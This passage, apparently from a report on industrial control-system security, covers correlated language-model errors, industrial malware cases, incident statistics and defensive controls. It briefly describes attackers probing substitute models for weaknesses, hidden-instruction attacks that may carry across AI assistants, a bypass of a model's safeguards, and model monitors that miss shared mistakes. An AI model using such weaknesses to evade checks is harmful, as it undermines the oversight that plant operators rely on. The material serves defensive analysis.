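Using different models would give little protection if they all made the same errors. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) treats shared errors as a separate danger from the failure of a single dominant model. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured them with multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. For every pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two had chosen the same wrong answer.

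| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM (Stanford) | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Using models from different companies did little to reduce shared errors. On HELM, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer only about two percentage points more often if they came from the same company than if they were similar models from different companies. On Hugging Face, the difference was about seven points. Accuracy had a larger effect. More accurate models make fewer mistakes, but their remaining mistakes are more alike. By the researchers' formula for HELM, two models from different companies that are both one standard deviation more accurate than average would give the same wrong answer about 74% of the time when both are wrong.

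This matters to a plant that uses one model to check another. Suppose each model gets 10% of questions wrong, and when both are wrong, they give the same answer 60% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 1% of questions and give the same wrong answer on 0.6%, so the second model exposes 94% of the first one's errors. If they fail on exactly the same questions, they give the same wrong answer on 6%, and the check exposes only 40% of the errors. Real pairs are probably somewhere in between, since a hard question is often hard for both. Kim and colleagues found a similar problem when one model graded others. The grader marked shared mistakes as correct, and so overrated models weaker than itself.

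Random choice is a rather low baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and people would probably also agree on them more often than chance. The test also used exam questions rather than pump faults, and most of the models are now out of date. It still shows that using different language models gives less protection than it seems to, but the exact percentages may not apply to a plant.

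#### Attacks that work on several models

If models make similar mistakes, an attacker may be able to practise on one and then deceive another. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that separately developed models may share vulnerabilities because they seem to process information in similar ways. Thapa and colleagues write that an attacker can sometimes build a working substitute for a private model from its answers to many questions. The attacker can then look for weaknesses in the substitute without alerting anyone.

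The best industrial evidence comes from the hydraulic test rig described earlier, where attacks developed on substitute detectors still worked, at least partly, on the originals. But the substitutes were trained on part of the same rig's data. A power grid has different sensors, so false readings that evade a pump's detector would not work on the grid's. An attack on language models has a better chance of working in several industries, because the models all take text as input. Researchers could test this by taking hidden instructions that work on a factory's AI assistant and counting how many also work, unchanged, on assistants in a hospital and a waterworks.

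### How an AI failure might spread between systems

Thapa and colleagues at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, consider how an AI failure in one system could reach even systems that do not use the same AI. For example, an attacker might corrupt a forecast of electricity demand. The grid operator then runs the wrong power stations, lines overload, protective relays disconnect them, and other sectors lose power. Thapa and colleagues argue that AI adds software links between systems, which do not appear on maps of cables and pipes, and that it could spread failures faster than people can respond. They also warn that protective systems that use AI could reinforce each other's reactions and make a disturbance worse.

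Ordinary automation produced two of these effects in the Iberian blackout. The generators' automatic protection made the disturbance worse, and staff had no time to intervene. A cascade can therefore spread too fast for operators to stop even without AI. AI would add the most danger where people now have time to think, such as when they plan the next day's generation.

Thapa and colleagues base their account on a literature review. They screened 250 records, mostly from 2015 to January 2026, and kept 226. They sorted those using fifty questions, ten for each of five aspects of risk. A source could count towards more than one aspect.

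| Aspect of risk | Sources |
|---|---|
| New capabilities for attack and defence | 157 |
| Ways in through data, models and suppliers | 65 |
| Human control over AI | 40 |
| Organisations' ability to respond | 35 |
| Spread between systems | 23 |

Only about a tenth of the sources address spread, while more than two thirds address capabilities. Thapa and colleagues call the evidence on spread "comparatively sparse" and explain that cascades are hard to observe and confirm. They warn that the counts measure publications, not how often incidents happen. The low number could mean that AI rarely causes cascades, that investigators fail to recognise them, or that few researchers have looked. The search required terms for recent kinds of AI, so it would have missed much of the older research on cascades between infrastructures.

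### One strong model or many weak ones

Sharing a model can also make plants safer. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* points out that when a provider corrects a defect, every insurer that adopts the new version benefits, and that users share the cost of development. A small waterworks could not afford to test a model as thoroughly as a large AI company can.

The June withdrawal shows how quickly a central repair can work. The government had acted on a report that Amazon researchers could bypass Fable 5's safeguards. By 30 June, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases and applied it to all users. By contrast, the number of exposed Unitronics controllers has barely fallen, because each owner has to act separately. But a central repair can also inconvenience every customer, as the new filter does by blocking more harmless requests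 during routine coding and debugging.

Whether a shared model is worthwhile depends on how much worse it is for plants to fail together. Suppose ten plants replace their separate models with a shared one that fails a quarter as often, but always at all ten. During a failure, none of them can lend the others engineers or spare capacity. Ten bakeries in different countries should probably still accept this, but ten power stations on one grid might reasonably refuse, because the grid can cover the loss of one station but not of all ten.

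Researchers could measure how much extra dependence a shared model creates. The insurance paper suggests comparing models built on a shared component with models trained separately, using the same storms and insured property, and repeating the comparison after each insurer has trained the shared model further on its own claims. Water companies could do the same with past demand and weather. If the further training made the companies' errors differ, a common model would be less dangerous than it appears.

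### When AI only advises

How a plant uses AI matters at least as much as who supplies it. IoT Analytics reports that the assistants in industrial software mostly leave final decisions to people. If such an assistant goes offline, staff lose its explanations and suggestions, but the programmable logic controller (PLC) keeps running the equipment. GE Vernova's power-plant assistant would keep working during a cloud outage because it runs on local computers.

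Human review can also stop an AI's bad advice from doing damage everywhere it is given. Suppose an assistant gives dangerous advice at 100 plants, and staff at each have a 90% chance of rejecting it. About ten plants would follow it, compared with all 100 if the AI acted alone. The plants would also ask the assistant at different times, so the first to notice the problem could warn the others. This protection is weaker if staff trust the assistant too much. Thapa and colleagues therefore recommend what they call bounded deployment, which combines human approval with narrow permissions, isolation from other systems and a way to undo what the AI has done.

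Mistakes in AI advice on PLC programs can last, because the programs keep running long after an engineer accepts them. Siemens now offers an AI agent that plans, writes and tests automation code, and has made it available to the more than 600,000 users of its engineering software. Siemens reports that the agent improves the quality of the work by up to 80%, so the average program may well become safer. But if the agent regularly failed to specify what a pump should do when a sensor stops responding, bakeries, waterworks and chemical plants could all end up with the same flaw. Correcting the model would protect only new programs. Someone would still have to find the flawed code at each plant, test a replacement and wait for a shutdown to load it.

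## How much of the risk belongs to one sector?

An attacker who exploited the same flaw in a pump's control program might spoil a batch of dough at a bakery, flood a street from a waterworks or start a fire at a chemical works. People who object to treating OT security as a single problem start from this difference. They accept that controllers and passwords are much alike everywhere, but argue that the hardest part of a serious attack begins after the intruder reaches the controller, and that little of what the intruder learns in one plant helps in the next.

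### Knowing what to do with a controller

Green, Krotofil and Abbasi (2017) argue in *On the Significance of Process Comprehension for Conducting Targeted ICS Attacks* that the difficulty of attacking an industrial system depends on what the attacker wants, though some people call such attacks easy and others call them impossible. Simple disruption can be easy, but making a process do something particular before anyone notices requires "process comprehension", an understanding of how the parts of a plant work together.

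They demonstrated this on a small model plant with tanks, pumps and valves, controlled by the kind of equipment that real utilities use. The attacker's goal was to overfill a tank while the operator's screen showed a normal level. The attacker had to find out which addresses in the controller's memory represented the pump, the valve and the water level, and no single device held all of that information. A copy of the program from an engineer's computer contained comments that explained some of it. A copy from the controller itself could consist of bare addresses, in which case the attacker had to fill the gaps from other sources, such as the operator interface or the plant's drawings.

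Hiding the attack took further knowledge. A second controller had its own level sensor and reported to a remote control room, so falsifying one reading was not enough. The attacker also had to know how long a pump could run dry, because people nearby might hear the damage.

Green and colleagues conclude that an attacker without such knowledge is unlikely to achieve more than "obvious, noticeable, immediately detectable disruption". Even two waterworks differ in size, equipment, age and settings, so the attacker has to study each one. They make an exception for simple attacks on an organisation that has installed the same device at all its sites.

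Suppose attackers need 30 days to develop a way into a popular controller and 20 days to study each plant that uses it. They could crudely shut down ten plants after the first 30 days. Manipulating all ten in a chosen way would take 230 days, and only the initial 30 days of work, or 13% of the total, would be reusable across plants. AI may shorten the 20 days, but someone still has to collect information from each site.

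The behaviour of criminals fits this argument. Security specialists often divide an industrial attack into two stages: the intrusion and the attack on the process itself. Dragos' *Industrial Ransomware Analysis for Q2 2026* (2026) covers 1,140 incidents at industrial organisations and reports no case in which a ransomware group reached the second stage, and Dragos' *Industrial Ransomware Analysis for the Fourth Quarter of 2025* reports no confirmed case. Production often stopped anyway, because the criminals had encrypted servers that the plant needed or managers shut it down as a precaution. Criminals who can get paid without reaching the second stage have little reason to learn how a plant works.

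Other research suggests that the barrier is lower for an attacker who only wants to stop a plant. *Identifying Near-Optimal Single-Shot Attacks on ICSs with Limited Process Knowledge* (2022) describes a method for choosing one component to attack with limited knowledge of how the system fits together. In simulations, it tended to choose components whose failure could shut the plant down. *PCaaD* (2021) relies on the ready-made functions in many control programs. Software that recognises such a function can work out part of what the program does, which automates some of the study that Green and colleagues did by hand. Both papers give much stronger evidence that an attacker could disrupt an unfamiliar plant than that an attacker could quietly misuse it for weeks.

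Some intruders are also doing the slow work of learning how industrial processes run. Dragos reports that a group it calls KAMACITE examined American industrial devices between March and July 2025. The group looked at operator interfaces, motor drives, meters and remote gateways together, which suggests it wanted to understand whole control loops. Another group, VOLTZITE, used engineering workstations to investigate what makes processes stop. This research brings in no money for months or years, so governments are much more likely than criminals to pay for it.

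### Five tools, from one plant to many industries

Attackers have built very few tools specifically for industrial equipment. The table lists five of the best known, from most specialised to most general.

| Tool | Target | What its authors had to know | Where else it could have worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet (discovered 2010) | Uranium centrifuges in Iran | The plant's arrangement of PLCs and motor drives, and how to damage its centrifuges | Almost nowhere without rewriting the physical attack |
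| TRITON (2017) | Safety system of a Saudi petrochemical plant | The private protocol and internal software of one type of safety controller | Other plants with that controller, mainly in oil, gas and chemicals |
| Industroyer (2016) | A substation in Kyiv | Several power-grid protocols and the addresses of the switches | Other power grids, with new addresses |
| FrostyGoop (2024) | District heating in Lviv, Ukraine | Modbus, and how the heating controllers used their memory | Any industry with reachable Modbus devices, with new settings |
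| PIPEDREAM (discovered 2022) | No known destructive use | PLCs from two manufacturers and several common protocols | Many industries, at least for crude disruption |

In Stuxnet, the reusable part of the attack was clearly separate from the part specific to its target. It spread through ordinary Windows computers and infected tens of thousands of them around the world. But it interfered with machinery only where it found the particular combination of Siemens controllers and motor drives it targeted, so a factory without that combination could have Stuxnet on every office computer and suffer no physical damage. Where it did find its target, it changed the speed of the centrifuges while showing operators recordings of normal operation.

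TRITON depended more on one product than on the plant's process. The attackers tried to install their own code on Triconex safety controllers, and the plant shut down when the controllers detected a fault. Triconex controllers protect equipment in several industries, so the attackers could have reused much of their work. But to cause an explosion, they would also have had to push the process into a dangerous state, which would have required knowledge of that plant.

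Industroyer cut power to part of Kyiv for about an hour. It sent commands in the protocols that grid equipment uses, so it could be used against other grids but not in a car factory. In 2022, attackers reused part of it against another Ukrainian power company, but defenders stopped them. Dragos argues that Stuxnet, TRITON and Industroyer all aimed to do more than cause an immediate shutdown. Each undermined the integrity of a process in ways that could cause physical damage, either during the attack or when staff restarted equipment without knowing that the attackers had changed it. Attacks with such aims require the most knowledge of the target.

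The FrostyGoop malware can work across sectors because it sends Modbus messages, which have the same format in a boiler house and a brewery. Attackers used it on heating controllers in Lviv in January 2024, and more than 600 apartment blocks lost heating for almost two days in freezing weather. An attacker could probably disrupt something at a brewery by using it to write random values to the controllers, but would have to study those controllers first to choose what to disrupt.

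The PIPEDREAM malware is the strongest evidence that the risk is not confined to one sector. Dragos' *CHERNOVITE developer of PIPEDREAM* calls it the first scalable attack framework that works across industries. It can attack PLCs from Schneider Electric and Omron, as well as products that use Modbus or CODESYS, software found in hundreds of manufacturers' devices. According to Dragos' *CHERNOVITE’s PIPEDREAM Malware Targeting Industrial Control Systems (ICS)*, it uses the controllers' normal functions rather than flaws in the Schneider or Omron products, so patching those products would not stop it. ASIS International quotes Dragos' chief executive, Robert M. Lee, as saying that such a tool is possible because industrial systems have become more alike.

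PIPEDREAM may also take less skill to use than to write. S&P Global (2022) reports Dragos' view that two of PIPEDREAM's components are easy to use, which suggests that its developers meant less capable attackers to operate them.

There are good reasons not to overrate PIPEDREAM, though. Dragos says it can carry out 38% of known industrial attack techniques, but that figure doesn't measure how many of the world's plants it could attack. CISA's *APT Cyber Tools Targeting ICS/SCADA Devices* explains that PIPEDREAM's tools control devices once attackers have entered the OT network. OPC Foundation's *CISA Alert (AA22-103A): APT Cyber Tools Targeting ICS/SCADA Devices* (2022) disputes CISA's claim that the tools compromise servers that use OPC UA, a standard for exchanging industrial data. The Foundation maintains that standard, so it has an interest in defending it, but its objection is reasonable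 because the tools use the protocol as intended, with passwords that the attackers got elsewhere. Nobody is known to have used PIPEDREAM destructively, so how it would perform in an unfamiliar plant is conjecture.

### What differs between industries

The same intrusion can also have very different consequences. The table compares four industries, using broad judgements about typical cases.

| | Electricity | Water | Car manufacturing | Rail |
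|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time until harm | Seconds on the grid | Hours to days, depending on stored water | Seconds near machinery, hours for output | Seconds after a wrong signal |
| Worst physical outcome | Long regional blackout, wrecked transformers or turbines | Unsafe drinking water, flooding | Deaths or injuries from machinery, fire | Collision or derailment |
| Ease of stopping safely | Easy for one generator, very hard for a grid | Easy for a few hours | Usually easy, but expensive | Usually easy, except in tunnels |
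| Manual fallback | Staff can operate switches at substations, but slowly | Often good if staff can reach the sites | Poor, since people cannot replace most robots | Slow running on spoken instructions |
| Security budget | High at large companies | Low at small utilities | High at carmakers, low at many suppliers | Varies widely |
| Typical attacker | Governments | Government-linked groups and opportunists | Ransomware criminals | Ransomware criminals and pranksters |

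How staff should respond depends most on how easily a process can be stopped safely. The CyberWire's *Process integrity as central to ICS security* (2019) summarises a talk by Joe Slowik, then at Dragos, who thought security specialists put too much emphasis on keeping processes running, when operators also have to be able to stop them. A car factory can stop at the first sign of trouble and lose only money. A generator can also disconnect safely, but if many disconnect at once they can bring down the grid, as happened in Spain in April 2025. A rule to shut down when in doubt would therefore suit car factories much better than power companies.

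Railways stop trains when something is wrong, so attackers can easily disrupt service but would find it hard to hurt people. In August 2023, pranksters or saboteurs in north-western Poland sent an unauthorised radio signal that ordered trains to stop. About 20 trains halted, and nobody was hurt. To cause a collision, an attacker would have had to defeat the signalling system's protections, which is much harder.

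Manual fallback is less dependable than plans may suggest. *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* (Muncaster, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 700 security professionals in which only 15% said they could fully sustain critical operations by hand for more than 48 hours, and 40% did not know. The published summary does not break these answers down by industry, so readers cannot tell from it whether waterworks, for example, are better prepared than car factories.

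Two cases from 2026 show that how much a plant can do manually during a disruption depends on the type of work. Mackay Sugar, an Australian producer, had to stop two mills in June after a cyber incident. Within about two days, it had resumed limited crushing by hand at one of them to process cane it had already harvested. At Foxconn's electronics plant in Wisconsin, staff recorded their hours on paper for about two weeks during a network outage in May, a workaround that covers timekeeping but not server assembly.

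Security budgets and attackers vary as much within industries as between them. Dragos wrote in 2021 that the electricity sector led other industrial sectors in security investment in many parts of the world. Yet Dataminr's *Cyber Intel Brief* (2026) describes a growing pattern of opportunistic ransomware and extortion against utilities with few resources. A small rural power company may have more in common with a village waterworks than with a national grid operator, since both small utilities have two or three technicians and attract the same criminals. For such companies, size could be a better guide than industry to the help they need.

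### What incident counts can and cannot show

Manufacturing appears in the statistics far more often than any other industrial sector. Dragos counted about 3,300 industrial organisations hit by ransomware in 2025. About 2,200 of them were manufacturers, according to Tangey's *Shining a light on cyber threats hiding on the plant floor* (2026). The total was almost double the 2024 figure of 1,693 reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Significant Rise in Ransomware Attacks Targeting Industrial Operations* (2026).

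The increase continued in the third quarter of 2026, with another 11% rise (Mooney, 2026, *Industrial Ransomware Analysis for Q3 2026*). Food Processing's *Manufacturing accounts for 69% of industrial ransomware incidents* reports 876 incidents at manufacturers in that quarter, 53 of them in the car industry.

Other companies report much lower shares for manufacturing. IBM's *X-Force Threat Intelligence Index 2026* (2026) says manufacturing accounted for 27.7% of the incidents that IBM's response teams handled in 2025. *Manufacturing Continues to Lead in Ransomware Attacks* (gHale, 2026) reports that the risk-management company Black Kite found 1,660 manufacturers among 7,551 ransomware victims, or about 22%.

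| Count | What it includes | Manufacturing |
|---|---|---|
| Dragos, 2025 | Industrial organisations hit by ransomware | About 67% |
| Dragos, second quarter of 2026 | Ransomware incidents at industrial organisations | 65% |
| IBM, 2025 | All kinds of incident at IBM's clients, in any industry | 27.7% |
| Black Kite, April 2025 to March 2026 | Publicly disclosed ransomware victims in any industry | 22% |

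Most of the gap between Dragos' and IBM's figures comes from which industries they include. IBM's figures cover banks, shops and law firms as well as industry, and finance alone makes up 27%. If we keep only manufacturing, energy (8%) and transport (8%), manufacturing's share rises to 63%, close to Dragos' figure. Dragos also counts construction as manufacturing, though another analyst might list it separately. Construction accounted for 176 of the 747 manufacturing incidents that Dragos counted in the second quarter of 2026.

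These shares don't measure the risk to a typical organisation, because there are far more manufacturers than power companies. In the same quarter, Dragos counted 747 incidents at manufacturers and eight at electric utilities, a ratio of about 93 to one. If there are more than 93 manufacturers for every electric utility worldwide, which is plausible, the average utility was more likely to be a victim than the average manufacturer. A fair comparison must also account for size, since criminals have little reason to extort a workshop with three employees.

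The counts for some sectors are too small to compare. Dragos found eight incidents at electric utilities, four at water utilities and three at railways. If electric and water utilities had the same expected number of incidents, a split at least as uneven as eight to four would occur by chance about 39% of the time. IBM's breakdowns have a similar problem. Its figures for what attackers did at energy companies are 29%, 29%, 14%, 14% and 14%, which is what seven cases split 2, 2, 1, 1 and 1 would produce.

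Uneven reporting distorts the comparison further. Dragos draws on public disclosures and on the websites where criminals name their victims. Criminals use these sites to pressure companies that have not paid, so an industry that tends to pay quickly will look safer than it is. Criminals may also exaggerate their claims, since a group can post a few stolen files and imply that it stopped a factory. IBM's sample has a different bias because it includes only IBM's own clients. In that sample, 68% of the manufacturing incidents were in the Asia-Pacific region and only 5% in Europe, whereas Dragos found Europe to be the second most affected region.

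Many companies also record OT incidents as IT ones. Infosecurity Magazine describes a case in which criminals encrypted the virtual machines that supported a plant's control software. They didn't touch any device that directly controlled equipment, but the operators could no longer see or control the process until staff rebuilt the systems. Manufacturers may misreport such cases most often, because IT and OT share a network domain at 46% of the manufacturing sites that Dragos assesses, the highest rate of any sector.

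Readers can also make the opposite error and take every attack on an industrial company for an attack on its machinery. Many of the 3,300 organisations on Dragos' list lost only data. The list is good evidence that criminals attack industrial companies on a large scale, but it can't be used to count how many production lines stopped.

A survey of randomly chosen organisations would avoid several of these problems because it would include those that had no incident. The survey that Muncaster reports is closer to this than a list of victims. It found that 34% of organisations had at least one incident in the past year, up from 22%, although people who had an incident may be more willing to answer. Publishing such results by sector and size would give a much better comparison than the present counts.

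### Which parts of an attack carry over

Attackers break into companies in almost the same way across industries. In IBM's sample, the most common method was to exploit internet-facing software, both at manufacturers (32%) and at financial firms (36%). According to Dragos, a leaked internal database from May 2026 showed that The Gentlemen, the criminal group that claimed the attack on Mackay Sugar, usually started with edge devices from Fortinet or Cisco and then went through much the same steps inside each network. Encrypting the servers behind the operator interfaces also works in any industry that runs them on ordinary computers.

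Attacks on controllers partly carry over from one sector to another. An intruder who can lock or erase one model of PLC can do so wherever its owners have left it exposed, as the water utilities and other victims found in July 2026. Attacking a different model requires some adaptation.

Attackers can reuse very little of the work needed to cause a chosen physical effect and hide it, but the main boundary is between plants rather than sectors. Green and colleagues argue that even an attacker who has mastered one waterworks has to study the next. Knowing the industry shortens that study, which is why the attackers behind Industroyer could reuse their work on another power company but not on a brewery. The process-knowledge argument therefore supports treating each plant as a separate problem at least as much as it supports treating each sector that way.

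The argument for relying on sector specialists is most persuasive for rare and dangerous attacks, such as one that disables a safety system and then overheats a reactor, because defending against those takes engineers who know the process. It is much less persuasive for the attacks that have caused most of the recent losses. The criminals who hit Colonial Pipeline and the intruders who stopped pumps in Minnesota did not need to understand pipelines or water treatment, and a specialist in either would have had no particular advantage in keeping them out.

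## Which controls work in every sector, and how good is the evidence?

A waterworks and a brewery can take a controller off the internet in the same way, because doing so requires no knowledge of water treatment or brewing. Many other controls also carry over between industries, but most deal with only one or two of the ways a problem crosses sectors.

| Problem | Controls that help most | What can still go wrong |
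|---|---|---|
| Repeated weakness | Inventories, removal from the internet | Intruders arrive by another route |
| Reusable attack | Zones, one-way gateways, controlled remote access, monitoring | Intruders misuse a connection that the rules allow |
| Common-mode failure | Diverse suppliers, staged updates | Different suppliers use the same hidden component |
| Cascade | Reserves, isolation plans, manual fallback | The outage lasts longer than the reserves or the staff |

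Independent safety systems and physical limits reduce the harm in all four cases, because they work regardless of why a process has become dangerous.

### Finding equipment and taking it off the internet

Owners need an inventory, a list of every device with its location, software version and connections, because they can't protect a controller they have forgotten about. Office security teams often build one by sending a message to every address on the network and recording the replies. In a plant, such a scan can knock an old controller offline, according to *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology*, guidance that CISA and four other US government bodies published in April 2026. Plants therefore rely mostly on software that monitors existing traffic. This software won't detect a standby pump's controller that sends nothing until the main pump fails, so someone still has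 to walk round the site to check the list.

In its August warning about Siemens controllers, the NSA recommends the same measures to owners in all six targeted sectors, starting with an inventory. It also tells owners to give their integrators the list of measures and ask them to carry it out, which matters for a small utility that has never configured its own controllers.

The British NCSC's *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, issued in January 2026 with seven partner agencies, recommends that owners look for their own equipment with the kind of scanning services attackers use, checking every public address they own, including those they think are unused. This works for a controller on the owner's connection. But a mobile modem uses the phone company's address, so a utility might find a forgotten modem sooner by checking its phone bills for SIM cards that nobody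 can explain.

Taking controllers off the internet is the most direct remedy for a repeated weakness, because strangers then can't reach a controller even if it still has its factory password. This would have blocked the method that intruders used against American water utilities in July 2026, but not the attack on the smaller Polish heat plant, which the attackers reached through a private network.

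### Zones and one-way gateways

IEC 62443, a series of international standards for industrial security, bases segmentation on zones and conduits. A zone is a group of devices with similar security needs, and a conduit is a controlled path between zones. At a waterworks, the pump controllers might form one zone, the chlorine equipment another and the safety system a third. Engineers decide which messages each conduit must carry and block the rest.

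Suppose a plant has 20 devices on one undivided network. An intruder who takes over one device can send messages to the other 19. If engineers divide the network into four zones of five, the intruder can reach only four other devices without passing through a conduit. NCSC also describes micro-segmentation, which applies the same idea to individual devices, so that a sensor can contact only its own controller. On the Polish mobile network, a rule that let each device contact only the grid operator would probably have blocked the route from the wind farm to the heat plant.

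Zones often fail in practice, and Dragos finds poor segmentation at most of the plants it assesses. CISA points to misconfigured networks, overly permissive rules and removable media such as USB sticks, which can carry malware between networks that aren't connected. Zones are also much weaker if the office and the plant use the same server to check passwords, so CISA recommends a separate server for OT, with no trust relationship between the two servers.

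Even a well-designed conduit has to let some traffic through. If managers need to know how long the pumps have run, the firewall must allow their query. Some firewalls can interpret industrial messages, so they can allow a request to read a value and block a request to change it. If the messages are encrypted, the firewall must decrypt them first, which makes it a more valuable target.

A one-way gateway, or data diode, uses hardware to let data flow in only one direction. In a typical design, a transmitter on the plant's side sends light down a fibre to a receiver on the office side, with no path back. The plant sends a copy of its production archive through the diode, and business computers query the copy. Unlike a firewall, a diode can't be opened to incoming traffic by a careless change to its settings.

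The diode does not check whether the data is accurate or safe, and a supplier cannot use it to send a new program into the plant. An owner could add a second diode pointing the other way, but NCSC advises against using a pair of diodes to restore two-way communication. Software on the plant's side would again have to process whatever arrived from outside.

### Remote access and zero trust

For suppliers who need access, NCSC recommends a broker, an intermediary computer in a buffer network at the plant's boundary. The plant and the supplier both connect to the broker, which relays messages between them, so the plant's equipment never has to accept a direct outside connection. The owner enables access only when there is work to do. A supplier who needs two hours a month would then have access for 0.3% of the year, and a stolen password alone would be useless the rest of the time. Limiting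 access hours does not stop an intruder who has taken over the supplier's laptop and waits for the next repair.

NCSC also prefers one well-protected gateway for all suppliers over a separate VPN for each. This gives the owner fewer entrances to guard, but one flaw or outage in the gateway affects every supplier's access. In terms of the four problems, the owner reduces a repeated weakness but accepts some common-mode risk.

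CISA's April guidance applies zero trust, an approach that assumes an intruder may already be inside the network and so checks each request by who is making it and in what circumstances. CISA says applying the usual IT methods throughout OT is "neither reasonable nor feasible". Operators on several shifts may share one account, and an old PLC can't check anyone's identity. The checks therefore have to happen before a request reaches the PLC, for example at a jump host that requires a second login factor. In some plants, physical access to the control room already serves as the second factor.

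Operators also need to be able to bypass the checks in an emergency. If the login server fails while a tank is overflowing, someone has to be able to stop the pump at once. Both sets of guidance therefore allow emergency accounts, and NCSC recommends that any attempt to use one trigger the security team's most urgent alarm.

Equipment that uses secure protocols can stop when a digital certificate expires. CISA considers signing messages generally safer than encrypting them. A signature lets the receiver check who sent a message and whether anyone altered it, but leaves the message readable, so an expired certificate need not halt the process. Eavesdroppers can also read signed messages, which matters more if the messages contain a secret, such as a vaccine recipe, than if they report a water level.

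CISA also advises owners to patch firewalls and remote-access systems more often than controllers. This is a sensible use of limited maintenance time, because firewalls and remote-access systems connect to outside networks and owners can often update them without stopping production.

### Monitoring

A plant repeats the same operations far more than an office does, which should make unusual activity easier to spot. CISA distinguishes two methods of detecting it, baseline and specification-based. Baseline detection uses the kind of anomaly detector described earlier. The detector has to learn from every mode of operation, or it may report the annual boiler test as an attack. In specification-based detection, engineers write down what the process is allowed to do. For example, a rule might trigger an alarm if a tank's measured level rises while every inlet valve is shut. Such a rule needs no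 training data, but its writer has to know the process well.

The NSA's list includes simpler alarms, such as one for any attempt to write to a controller outside planned maintenance hours. Attackers may still be able to exploit the maintenance hours. The NCSC notes that staff sometimes switch off alerts during maintenance, and advises them to check that the work is genuine.

Monitoring also provides the records that investigators need afterwards. SecureWorld's *OT/ICS Report* says Dragos found that in most of the 2025 cases that began with a vague suspicion, nobody had recorded the data needed to confirm an attack. But a sensor cannot contain an attack by itself, so a small waterworks with nobody to respond to its alarms gains little from one beyond the records.

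### Safety systems and physical limits

A safety system protects a process only if an attacker can't disable it along with the ordinary controls. CISA recommends putting the two in separate network segments. Separate power supplies and sensors also help. If the safety system and the PLC share a water-level sensor, a falsified reading will cause both to respond incorrectly.

Some limits do not depend on software. A spring-loaded valve releases steam when the pressure gets too high, and a mechanical stop prevents a robot arm from reaching a walkway. Engineers can also choose equipment that is too weak to do serious harm. Suppose a waterworks normally adds 1 milligram of chlorine to each litre of water, using a pump that can deliver 50 times that dose. An attacker who sets the pump to maximum raises the dose to 50 milligrams per litre. If the pump can deliver only three times the normal dose,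 the same command raises it to 3 milligrams per litre.

The smaller pump is not enough if the attacker also cuts the flow of water to a tenth, because the concentration then rises to 30 milligrams per litre. The engineers therefore need a second limit, such as a flow switch wired directly to the dosing pump's power supply. Finding which combinations of attacker actions are dangerous takes knowledge of the process, so other sectors can reuse the principle but not the design.

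Physical limits also have drawbacks. The smaller pump might not supply enough chlorine when the incoming water is unusually dirty. A limit that prevents an explosion may still stop production, so it protects people better than it protects supply.

### Second suppliers and staged updates

Suppose a waterworks has two pumps with the same make of PLC, and each year there is a 1% chance of a fault that disables every PLC of that make, and so both pumps. If the pumps have different makes, each with an independent 1% risk, the chance of losing both in the same year falls to 0.01%, while the chance of losing at least one rises to 1.99%. Using a second supplier roughly doubles the number of faults staff have to deal with but makes losing both pumps a hundred times less likely. The benefit is smaller if both makes contain the same software component, as many do.

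Few companies have a second supplier ready. *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?* (Hinton, 2026) reports that SANS asked organisations what would happen if their main automation supplier disappeared overnight. Only 10% of respondents said they could operate indefinitely, and 58% said they would have to stop within a year. Changing suppliers would take one to three years for 42% and three to five years for another 28%. A company that wants supplier diversity therefore has to build it in when it replaces equipment, and pay for extra spare parts and training for decades.

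Staged updates are much cheaper. A supplier with 100 customers installs a new version at five, waits, and continues only if nothing goes wrong. The faulty CrowdStrike update did its damage in 78 minutes, so a two-hour pause after the first 5% of computers would probably have spared most of the others. A pause that short would not catch a fault that appears only at the end of the month. A longer one would catch more faults but would leave the remaining customers exposed for longer to any flaw the update was meant to fix.

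### Running without the network

An isolation plan sets out how a plant will disconnect from outside networks and what will keep working afterwards. NCSC describes three versions. A plant with an undivided network may have to cut every outside connection. A better-segmented plant can cut only the affected service, such as one supplier's access. A plant with a data diode may be able to keep sending readings out while closing every other connection. This is valuable to a grid operator, which still needs to know what a power station is producing.

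Disconnecting a plant can itself cause cascading failures if another plant depends on its data. NCSC therefore asks owners to identify in advance the connections whose loss would be unsafe or have national consequences. Owners also have to check their contracts, because a supplier who normally repairs equipment remotely may have no obligation to send anyone to the site.

If the central control software is lost too, staff have to run the process by hand. Only 15% of respondents to the 2026 SANS survey said they could fully do so for more than 48 hours, and 40% did not know. *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Zorz, 2026) reports that another 34% were partially capable. The remaining 11% or so presumably could not do it.

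Two days of manual operation is a hard test because it takes so many people. Suppose a technician normally looks after 12 wells from a laptop. If one person can run three wells by hand, the utility needs four people on each of three daily shifts, or 12 people a day before allowing for rest days.

Security chiefs were much more confident than the staff. In a separate SANS survey, all the chiefs who answered expected production to continue if attackers took over the whole office network, 62% with temporary manual control and 38% indefinitely on isolated control systems. Hinton points out that the two surveys asked different questions and that SANS does not say how many chiefs responded. Losing the office network is also less serious than losing central control, so both groups could be right. The chiefs' exercises still leave room for doubt, because 83% require the enterprise IT security team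 but only 58% require the plant managers and frontline operators who would have to run the process.

An earlier SANS survey was more encouraging. According to Christopher, 56% of organisations in 2023 had a documented, exercised plan for running at reduced or manual capacity. This is consistent with the 15%, because a plan to run at half capacity for an afternoon would count in 2023 but not in 2026. Organisations can also lose skills faster than they lose plans. In the 2026 survey, 68% said that losing one or two key people would delay their response or put it at severe risk.

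Owners also need to prepare for recovery. CISA advises them to back up the controllers' programs, start-up values and lists of connections, and to keep licensed copies of the engineering software on site. Some old devices have no backup function, so owners may have only a printed diagram or a configured spare. Staff at the smaller Polish heat plant could restore their controllers quickly because they had working backups.

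### Working rules for AI

The joint guidance of December 2025 groups its advice on AI into four principles: understand AI, consider whether to use it in OT, establish governance and testing, and build in oversight and ways to fail safely. The principles are easier to apply as answers to five practical questions. The example is a waterworks that wants AI to schedule its pumps to run when electricity is cheap.

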